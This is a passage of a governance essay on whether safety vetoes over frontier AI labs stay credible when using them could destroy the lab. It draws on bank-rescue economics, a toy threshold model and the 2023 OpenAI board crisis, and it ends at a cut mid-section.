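# Keeping an AI lab's safety veto credible when using it could destroy the lab

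## What a safety veto is and how a threat of collapse defeats it

A safety veto is the formal power to stop an AI lab's training run, release or service, or to remove the lab's leaders, on safety grounds. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have given this power to a board, a trust or a committee, and in June 2026 the US government used a version of it. But using the veto could destroy the lab. Staff might leave for a rival, investors might stop funding it, and customers might switch to another supplier within days. An overseer (whoever holds the veto) who foresees this may back down, and if the lab's leaders expect that, they can carry on as though the veto did not exist.

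The collapse threat is the prospect that using the veto will destroy the lab. The threat exists even if nobody states it, as long as the engineers have offers elsewhere and the overseer knows it. A veto is credible if the people subject to it expect the overseer to use it when its conditions are met, so a veto can be legally valid and still not be credible.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab's veto is credible. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said that the committee can request delays to a model's release but declined to say whether it had ever had to halt one (Fortune, 2025). His silence is equally consistent with a veto so credible that nobody tests it and one that nobody would dare to use. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the terms of the trust that oversees Anthropic were published, makes a similar complaint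 that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That definition is mainly meant for humanity's control over its future, but it also implies that an overseer who can order a halt and cannot enforce it does not control the lab.

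Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept the usual criticism that self-appointed guardians of a company's mission will do too little, because founders, investors and staff who hold shares all put pressure on them. But they argue that guardians may also do too much, since they answer to nobody who loses money by their decisions, and may even damage the mission they were guarding. This is a good reason to keep the words "when its conditions are met" in the definition of credible, because the lab's leaders gain nothing by behaving well if an overseer might use the veto at any time.

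### What a lab sells and what it depends on

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Training is a large computation, lasting weeks or months, that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run the model, with or without the company that made it. If the company stops operating, the weights still exist, and somebody has to guard, sell or delete them.

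Most of the leading labs keep their model weights private and sell access to the model. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to move them to fixed multi-year contracts, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver.

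The company's own obligations are much firmer. It runs its models largely on rented machines, and by the autumn it had signed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and the company must pay much of it whether or not anybody uses the machines. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers, so a halt that displeased one of them could harm the lab in several ways at once.

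A company in this position has to keep raising money. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026. Its public share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). After the banks managing the sale used their option on extra shares, the total rose to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion. Investors pay such prices because they expect growth, and a safety halt puts that expectation in doubt.

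A lab's scarcest resource is probably its people. Perhaps a few hundred at each company know from experience how to complete a frontier training run successfully, and rivals would hire most of them immediately. They often hold shares too, so a veto that destroys the company would also wipe out their savings. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, about 700 of its 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision.

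A company's board of directors chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires everyone else. In an ordinary company, the stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, which, as Anthropic observes in its account of its own governance, pushes directors to put the stockholders' financial interests first. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. This form gives directors legal room to turn down profit for the sake of safety, but gives the public no means of making them do so. OpenAI's charter goes further. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide safety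 and security questions.

### Four acts that go by one name

Arguments about whether an overseer "would really do it" often go wrong because the two sides have different acts in mind. Blocking a release, halting a training run, removing the leaders and closing the company would do very different amounts of damage.

Blocking a release is usually the mildest use of a veto. The lab keeps its staff, its weights and the products it already sells, but loses the new model's income and some ground to rivals. Withdrawing a model already in service is harsher because customers have begun to rely on it, but a lab can survive that too. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company had released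 Fable widely only that week. The Commerce Department later lifted the curbs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic's revenue in the next quarter was 47 percent higher than in the quarter of the stoppage. This is limited evidence that a lab could survive using its own veto, because the order came from outside, so the staff had no reason to turn on their board, and Anthropic could tell everyone it expected the models back soon.

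Halting a training run threatens next year's products rather than today's. It also leaves machines idle. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, or about $54 million a day. The idle machines would cost less than that, because a single run uses only part of the computing and engineers can turn some of the machines to other work. The lab would probably lose more by falling behind, and that loss grows with every week that competitors keep training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets its AI to improve its AI. A lab that believes this about itself will regard a long halt as almost fatal.

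Removing the leaders has provoked the strongest reaction of any safety intervention so far, even though the overseer only has to take a vote and no machine stops or customer loses service. This may be because employees are usually more loyal to people than to a launch date, and because a dismissal is hard to present as temporary. Removing the leaders also doesn't stop dangerous work by itself. Somebody has to take over and give different orders, and there must be staff left to follow them.

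Closing the company is the most destructive step an overseer can take, and none has yet done it to a frontier lab. A threat of collapse won't deter an overseer who has already decided that the lab should cease to exist. The overseer may still hold back because of harm to outsiders who depend on the lab's services, or because of displacement, the share of the dangerous work that resumes elsewhere once the staff have found new jobs.

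This ranking can change with circumstances. A release block that lasts a year may do more damage than a change of chief executive that the staff wanted anyway. But the ranking helps clarify the collapse threat, which is that an overseer who attempts one of the milder acts will bring about the last one without having planned to.

### Who holds the veto

Overseers come in several kinds, and each has at least one example today.

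- A nonprofit parent: the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's operating company and, as Fried and Reiter describe, appoints every one of its directors.
- A trust: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Through a special class of shares it elects a majority of the board, under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
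- A board committee: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, may halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware's attorney general set this out in a statement that appears in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.
- A regulator: the US Commerce Department imposed the June 2026 order through export controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic replied that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process that rests on statute and technical facts.
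- A court: judges and juries act only when somebody sues. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Courts can also review what another public authority has done to a lab, and have done so in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War.

The threat of collapse affects some of these veto holders more than others. If the lab collapses, its trust or safety committee has nothing left to oversee, and the trustees lose whatever influence over AI they hoped to have. A regulator or judge would still be in office. But public officials have fears about jobs, tax revenue and foreign competitors, and a large enough lab can exploit them.

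### The comparison with banks

Governments have faced a version of this problem with banks. A bank is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much harm that people expect the government to rescue it. The government can announce that it will let a reckless bank fail, but when the bank is about to fail, keeping that promise would mean frozen payments and a spreading panic, so a rescue looks better. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the bank too little for its risks, and the bank takes more of them because someone else will bear the loss, which is called moral hazard. A lab is in much the same position if stopping it would do more damage than its overseer is willing to accept. Anthropic lists the financial risk that banks impose on everyone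 else among its examples of effects on outsiders that ordinary corporate governance handles badly, and it expects AI's effects to be larger.

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators began planning in advance how a large bank could fail without taking the economy with it, so that an official might reasonably let one fail. Promising to be braver next time had not achieved much. Similar planning could help an AI overseer, who would need less resolve to act if the consequences were bearable.

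The comparison is limited mainly because a bank's failure is nearly always financial, whereas an overseer may have to stop a lab that is thriving. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, but Rijo quotes the company's explanation that this came mainly from computing rented at short notice and a charge for matching donations, and neither is a sign of decline. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An overseer will not be able to tell from a balance sheet when that danger has arrived. The evidence will be technical and open to dispute, and the owners will have strong reason to dispute it because they will not yet have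 lost anything.

Prosperity helps in one respect, because a thriving lab can pay for its own pause. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale. Displacement is a harder problem, because an overseer who stops a lab's dangerous work achieves very little if that work moves to a competitor. Bank regulators, by contrast, are pleased if a closed bank's business passes smoothly to a competitor.

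Anyone who designs or judges a safety veto therefore has to estimate whether the overseer would use it, find out what the threat of collapse depends on, and study what bank regulators planned and how well their plans held up when large firms were failing. They then have to decide who may stop work, remove people and overrule decisions. They also have to work out how the lab can keep its services running and retain its money and staff if the veto is used, and when a public authority should take over. Finally, they have to test the plan and judge whether anyone believes it.

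## Calculating whether the veto would be used

The time inconsistency behind bank rescues affects many other policies. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains it with the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government announces that it will build no dams, and people would live elsewhere if they believed it. But they can see that the government will protect the houses once enough of them are standing, so they build, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees.

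Kydland and Prescott assume that the government in this example knows the effects of its actions and wants what society wants, yet it still gets the worse result. This result depends on their assumption that people decide what to do now partly by predicting what the government will do later. When the time comes to choose, the government ignores the effect those predictions had on people's behavior, because that behavior is in the past. A plan made at the outset would have taken that effect into account. People need only a rough idea of how the government decides for this to happen. The background paper to Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize gives tax rates and monetary policy as examples of such decisions.

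By the time an overseer wants to use the veto, the lab has accumulated customers, contracts and staff shareholdings that the veto could put at risk. A trustee who backs down may therefore be making the best choice available at that point.

### Why regulators leave bad banks open

Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, studied the same problem for banks. They asked when a regulator will close a bank, which may differ from when it should. Their key assumption is that the regulator cannot commit itself in advance, so it will close the bank only if closing looks better at that moment than leaving it open, whatever it announced earlier. A bank that understands this can choose its risks accordingly.

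Leaving a bank open is also the easier choice. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) describe a supervisor who wants a troubled bank's shareholders to put in more money but cannot legally make them. If they refuse, the supervisor can force new capital into the bank or let it carry on with too little and hope it recovers. A supervisor worried about their career or political pressure may prefer to hope. A lab's overseer could similarly ask for another month of tests while the work continues.

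The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed a related pattern in the state-owned firms of socialist economies. These firms had budgets, but the state covered their losses, so managers stopped treating the budget as a limit. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint and attributed it largely to the state's paternal attitude to its firms. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995) later showed that it can arise without paternalism. In their model, a funder cannot tell good projects from bad at the start and cannot commit to abandoning the bad ones. Once the funder has spent money on a bad project, finishing it may cost less than the finished project is worth, even though the funder would never have started it knowing it was bad. An overseer deciding whether to veto a half-finished training run is in much the same position.

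Firms can also protect themselves by failing together, which Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer (2007) called "too many to fail". Farhi and Tirole summarize the argument in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). If one of two banks fails, the other can profit by buying it, so each would like to be the survivor. The argument depends on the regulator rescuing both banks if both fail. If that rescue is worth more to a bank than the chance to buy a failed rival, the two banks will choose the same risks.

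Farhi and Tirole's own model reaches a similar result through the central bank. Cutting interest rates helps banks that have borrowed too much for too short a time, but it affects the whole economy, so part of its cost is the same however many banks are in trouble. The central bank won't cut rates for only a few banks. If nearly all of them are in trouble, it has little choice, and a bank that stayed cautious has merely earned less than the others. The result depends on the central bank being unable to target its support precisely and on the cost being partly fixed. Splitting the banks into smaller ones doesn't help in this model, because the danger comes from the risks they share.

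AI labs could be in a similar position without any agreement between them. Stopping a dangerous kind of training may prevent most of the danger if only one lab is attempting it. But if four are, the overseer of one can expect that lab's staff and customers to find the same work at the others. The parallel with Farhi and Tirole is loose, since a lab's trustees oversee a single firm and a central bank deals with all the banks. A public authority could stop all four labs, but it would have to face the customers of all four at once.

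Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two conditions for the frontier AI industry to be too big to fail. An AI disaster must be large enough to force the government to respond, and the industry must seem important enough to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. Trout considers the first condition met until somebody rules out more of the catastrophic risks, and thinks the second is increasingly likely to be met.

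### A threshold for using the veto

A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, can show how these pressures combine. In it, an overseer is deciding whether to stop a disputed act, such as a training run or a release.

- p is the chance that the act causes the harm.
- H is the size of that harm.
- q is the chance that the veto destroys the lab.
- L is the loss to the overseer's own mission if it does.
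- d is the displacement, from 0 (none of the dangerous work resumes elsewhere) to 1 (all of it does).

The veto prevents an expected harm of p(1 − d)H and costs the overseer an expected qL. The overseer uses it when p(1 − d)H is greater than qL, so the lowest probability of harm at which it will act is:

p* = qL / ((1 − d)H)

Suppose H is 100 and L is 20, so the overseer regards the harm as five times as bad as losing the lab. At a fragile lab, where q is 0.9 and d is 0.5, the threshold is 18/50, or 0.36. The overseer would therefore allow a training run that it thought had a one-in-three chance of causing the disaster. At a sturdier lab, where q and d are both 0.2, the same overseer with the same values would have a threshold of 4/80, or 0.05.

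If the trustees of the fragile lab had promised to stop anything with more than a 5 percent chance of disaster, the promise would be time-inconsistent, because they would not keep it when the risk was between 5 and 36 percent.

Displacement, d, counts only work that happens elsewhere because of the veto, not work rivals would have done anyway. The work may become more dangerous when it moves. If half of it resumes at a company where it is twice as dangerous, d is effectively 1 and the veto has not reduced the danger. Work that resumes a year late, after safety research has advanced, should count for less. At the fragile lab, the threshold passes 1 once d exceeds 0.82, so the overseer would not act even if it were certain of the harm.

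A collapse also tends to increase displacement, because it puts the whole staff on the job market. If 54 percent of the dangerous work resumed after a collapse and 11 percent after a halt that the lab survived, d would average about 0.5 at the fragile lab and 0.2 at the sturdier one. Making a lab likelier to survive a veto therefore reduces both the expected loss from using the veto and the share of dangerous work that resumes afterward.

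L is largest for trustees who can influence AI only through one lab, especially if they also believe that their lab is more careful than its competitors. That belief is a common reason for founding a safety-minded lab.

A lab that knows its overseer's threshold can take any risk just below it. It may also present its evidence so that p seems lower than it is. But raising q may help it most, because that raises the threshold in every later dispute as well. If the sturdier lab raised q from 0.2 to 0.9 and displacement stayed at 0.2, the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.225. To raise q, the lab could sign loans that fall due if training stops, pay staff mainly in shares that a halt would make worthless, or avoid preparing a successor to its chief executive. These choices would hurt the lab badly if the overseer ever used the veto, but a lab that expects its overseer to back down doesn't expect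 that to happen.

None of this has to be deliberate. Anthropic's long-term commitments to pay for computing probably raise q, but the company's need for computing is enough to explain them. A lab can also exaggerate q, because the overseer acts on its own estimate and has little experience to check it against. Authorities have sometimes feared collapses that did not happen.

### Binding the overseer or lowering the cost

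The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the ability to retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and an enemy who knows this may withdraw. A lab could make a similar commitment through a charter clause requiring the trustees to stop any model that fails a certain test. If nobody could waive the clause, the lab's leaders would expect the trustees to apply it and would usually avoid triggering it, so the trustees would seldom have to risk destroying the lab by using the veto.

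The clause is weaker if somebody can waive it. Suppose the trustees can set it aside during the crisis, but doing so brings embarrassment, lawsuits and delay, a total loss of A. They will use the veto when p(1 − d)H + A is greater than qL, so the threshold falls to (qL − A)/((1 − d)H). If A is 3, the fragile lab's threshold falls only from 0.36 to 0.30. To bring it down to 0.05, A would have to be 15.5, nearly as much as the expected loss of 18 from using the veto. A commitment is only as strong as the loss from undoing it, and during a crisis the staff and investors will press whoever can undo it.

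American bank law shows that a strict-sounding rule can leave regulators a lot of freedom. In 1991 Congress required "prompt corrective action" against weak banks. But *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* points out that the same law requires regulators to deal with troubled banks in the least costly way and gives them wide discretion over how. A regulator who wants to wait can usually argue that waiting is cheaper.

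Some commitments do hold, such as patents, which are Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government let everyone copy it, yet hardly anyone proposes withdrawing patents for that reason. This is probably in part because a patent's owner can sue and has plenty of money at stake. By contrast, a safety veto mostly protects members of the public who don't know that the dispute is happening.

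The other remedy is to reduce q and d in advance, so that using the veto is the better choice when the time comes. Several models of bank rescues support this approach. In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, Chari and Kehoe (2013) model costly bankruptcies that give managers a reason to behave well, but that a government unable to commit itself will step in to prevent. Limiting firms' debt beforehand removes the temptation to intervene. Farhi and Tirole recommend a cap on short-term debt, applied first to the institutions the authorities would be most tempted to save. Keister and Narasiman compare the two remedies and find that forbidding rescues leaves people worse off than allowing them and taxing short-term debt. These are theoretical results about banks, and labs have no depositors, but the second remedy has the same advantage for labs, because it doesn't rely on anyone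 choosing what looks like the worse option in the middle of a crisis.

Preparations to reduce the damage a veto would do to the lab need the cooperation of the lab itself, which gains from staying fragile. But they can help without succeeding completely. With q at 0.5 and d at 0.4, the threshold is 10/60, or about 0.17, less than half of the fragile lab's. They also make commitments more useful. The penalty of 3 that hardly affected the fragile lab would lower the sturdier lab's threshold from 0.05 to about 0.01.

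### If the veto becomes too easy

An overseer may use the veto too often if using it does the lab little harm. The model so far leaves out the loss from stopping something harmless, F, which includes the benefits that customers miss while they wait. A veto causes this loss with probability 1 − p, so the overseer should act when p(1 − d)H is greater than qL + (1 − p)F. The threshold becomes (qL + F)/((1 − d)H + F). With F at 10, the results are as follows.

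| q | d | Threshold without F | Threshold with F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

False alarms matter most where using the veto would do the lab little damage. Counting them triples the sturdier lab's threshold but raises the fragile lab's by less than a third. Even if a veto could never destroy the lab, an overseer who took false alarms seriously would wait until the chance of harm reached about 11 percent, with d at 0.2. The objection is therefore strongest against overseers who don't bear F themselves. Trustees who ignore customers' losses would act at 5 percent when they should wait for 16. A lab's fragility does make such trustees more reluctant to use the veto, but by the same amount whether or not the danger is real.

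Making the veto more likely to be used could also cause a run on the lab before anyone uses it. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2018) finds that depositors run on a bank preemptively more often when the regulator tolerates fewer withdrawals before stepping in. Lenders and large customers might similarly leave a lab at the first rumor of a veto, which would push q back up. Engineers have less reason to hurry, since a rival will probably still want to hire them a month later.

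The second objection, that a lab which can survive a veto has less to fear from provoking one, is partly right. The deterrent to a lab's leaders is roughly the chance of a veto multiplied by what they would lose from it. If they are considering an act with a 20 percent chance of disaster, the fragile lab's overseer would not veto it (leaving F aside), so the prospect of ruin doesn't deter that lab's leaders. The sturdier lab's overseer would veto it, so even a moderate loss deters its leaders more. Above 36 percent, both overseers would use the veto, and the fragile lab's leaders have more to lose.

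Leaders may also take more risk if they expect the public to pay for the damage. Trout notes that this help could take forms other than a bailout, such as emergency services, relief for victims, or favorable loans and contracts afterwards. One answer is to keep the lab's services running for outsiders while its owners and leaders bear the losses. But at an AI lab, many of the owners are also staff. If a veto wipes out their shares, they have less reason to stay, which raises q again.

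## Finding what the threat rests on: OpenAI in 2023 and Ben and Jerry's in 2021

An overseer who wants to lower q, the chance that a veto destroys the lab, has to know what makes it high. The best evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. In the spring of 2026, several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. These witnesses had reputations and in some cases fortunes to protect, and the case did not depend on whether the dismissal was right. But their testimony and text messages show what many of them feared and when.

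OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose directors controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Microsoft owned 49 percent of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, according to Fried and Reiter. OpenAI had told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and they could not remove the nonprofit's directors. Few overseers have had a stronger formal veto than those directors. Besides Altman, the board consisted of Greg Brockman, its chair and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

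### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said this was not feasible while Altman's friends made up most of the board. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

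At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman by video call that he was fired. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI under Murati while privately pressing for Altman's return. Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

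Over the weekend the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned to bring Altman back. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that this was not such a case.

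The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. He recalled Toner as the most supportive director, but she publicly disputed his account, according to Marketing AI Institute. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes her testimony that making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering". A merger might have kept the researchers together under new leaders. The merger was the closest thing the board had to a resolution plan, and the directors seem to have started on it only after the dismissal.

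By Sunday, November 19, Murati was trying to get Altman reinstated. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that Altman's dismissal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at the company, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages that night. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and at one point he offered to "just walk away" if that would help.

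On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Field puts the eventual total above 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Murati mentioned his signature when she told Microsoft's technology chief that the board was close to resigning. Sutskever explained in court, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

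Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority of the remaining board, so they could hold out even after Sutskever changed his mind. They did so until the night of Tuesday, November 21, when they agreed to reinstate Altman. Everyone but D'Angelo left the board, two new directors joined, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

### Seven supports of the collapse threat

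The executives' warning that OpenAI would be destroyed depended on several things, which an overseer should examine separately. A threat is real if the damage would happen regardless of what people expected. It is a bluff if the people making it would not carry it out, and self-fulfilling if it would come true only because enough people believed it.

The staff's threat to leave was probably mostly self-fulfilling. Nobody can train a frontier model alone, so a researcher has good reason to stay if colleagues are staying and to go if they are going. The letter also doesn't show how many people wanted Altman back for his own sake. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and whose support the board might have hoped for, told the jury that she signed only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Bringing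 Altman back seemed to her the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Campbell is only one witness, called by Musk's lawyers more than two years later, and it is hard to know how many others reasoned as she did. Some people would have left anyway. Murati was already worried about losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI.

Microsoft's offer of jobs was probably real, since Microsoft had the money and the computers and wanted the research to continue. But it would have preferred Altman's reinstatement, because a collapse would have ruined its stake in OpenAI. The offer also weakened Toner's argument. If OpenAI's destruction was acceptable, L in the threshold model was close to zero, and the risk of collapse was no reason to back down. But if nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft together, d would have been close to 1, and the dismissal would have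 prevented almost nothing. If Campbell was right about Microsoft, the dismissal would even have made matters worse.

The effect of staff wealth was more mixed. The pending share sale gave employees a strong reason to want the crisis over, since Thrive was unlikely to pay the same price for a company without a settled leader. But a mass move to Microsoft would have made their shares nearly worthless, which made the threat to leave look more like a bluff, unless Microsoft was going to compensate everyone. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about his own shares. He may have been an exception, or may prefer to remember it that way. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

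OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing, and a new chief executive could not have found a replacement on that scale within weeks. Microsoft made no public threat that weekend to cut off the supply, but the directors would have known that their main supplier wanted Altman back.

Investors could have refused to provide more money, which would have hurt a company that was spending heavily. But the full effect would have taken months, and OpenAI's investors would have lost nearly all their investment in a collapse. Their threat was partly a bluff, because some would probably have put in more money to protect what they already had if the board had held firm and much of the staff had stayed. Customers had little time to act in five days. They would matter more at a lab like Anthropic in 2026, which earns most of its revenue from businesses that can leave at short notice.

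The board itself created the threat's last support by failing to make a public case. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported. Employees heard very little of this at the time. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati could have told the staff that her own complaints had contributed to the decision, but Toner said she seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so. Toner thought that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati says that she had criticized Altman but wanted him to stay, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former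 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) also reports her fear that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Publishing the evidence might not have saved the board. Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati's account and had not checked it with several of the people his memo named. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. A purely technical case would also have been difficult. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" (Lopatto, 2026), and the directors had no clear-cut test of safety to point to.

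The same seven supports can serve as a checklist for other labs.

| Support | What to find out about a lab | What would have weakened it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff exit | How many would leave if they expected most colleagues to stay | A successor whom senior researchers had already agreed to work for |
| A ready new employer | Who could hire a whole research team within a week | A limit on mass hiring in Microsoft's investment contract, if a court would enforce it |
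| Staff wealth | What employees would lose, and when they can next sell shares | Completing the share sale before the dismissal |
| Computing supplier | Whether it can cut supply after a change of leaders | Guaranteed supply for a fixed period, or a second supplier |
| Investors | How long the lab can operate without new money | A cash reserve under the board's control |
| Customers | How quickly they can leave | A promise of uninterrupted service from the first day |
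| No public case | Whether the overseer could publish its reasons immediately | An outside inquiry before the vote, with findings ready to publish |

The self-fulfilling parts of the threat are probably the easiest to weaken, because that mostly means giving people a reason to expect the lab to survive. OpenAI's board gave people a reason to expect the lab to fail when it replaced its own interim chief executive within two days.

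### How Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's board

Holding firm may not be enough if somebody else can undo the overseer's decision. The directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream company, learned this in a dispute that Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors chose who filled their seats, and only a majority of them could remove one of the nine. They could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. By the board's account, its objections persuaded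 Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's should not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in the occupied West Bank, but Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling there and continue in Israel. The chief executive added a line to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned it.

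More than thirty American states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a thousandth of the company's market value. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, and its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022. Fried and Reiter treat both as consequences of the dispute, which is questionable. Unilever published disappointing results the same week, and the news reports they cite link the fall in the shares to commodity prices and the chief executive's departure to a failed acquisition and the arrival of an activist investor.

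In June 2022, about six months before Zinger's license expired, Unilever gave him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names, which made him the owner of the business instead of a licensee. The independent directors sued and settled, then sued again over the settlement. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and they and the removed directors have challenged the changes in court.

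Neither Unilever nor Ben & Jerry's was close to collapse, so we can learn little about q from this case. But it is an extreme example of displacement, because all the activity the board tried to stop continued under another owner. An AI lab's overseer could have the same problem if it can forbid the lab to release a model but someone else can sell or license the weights to a company outside the overseer's control. The checklist therefore needs an eighth entry, on who can transfer the assets.

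### Too much power or too little

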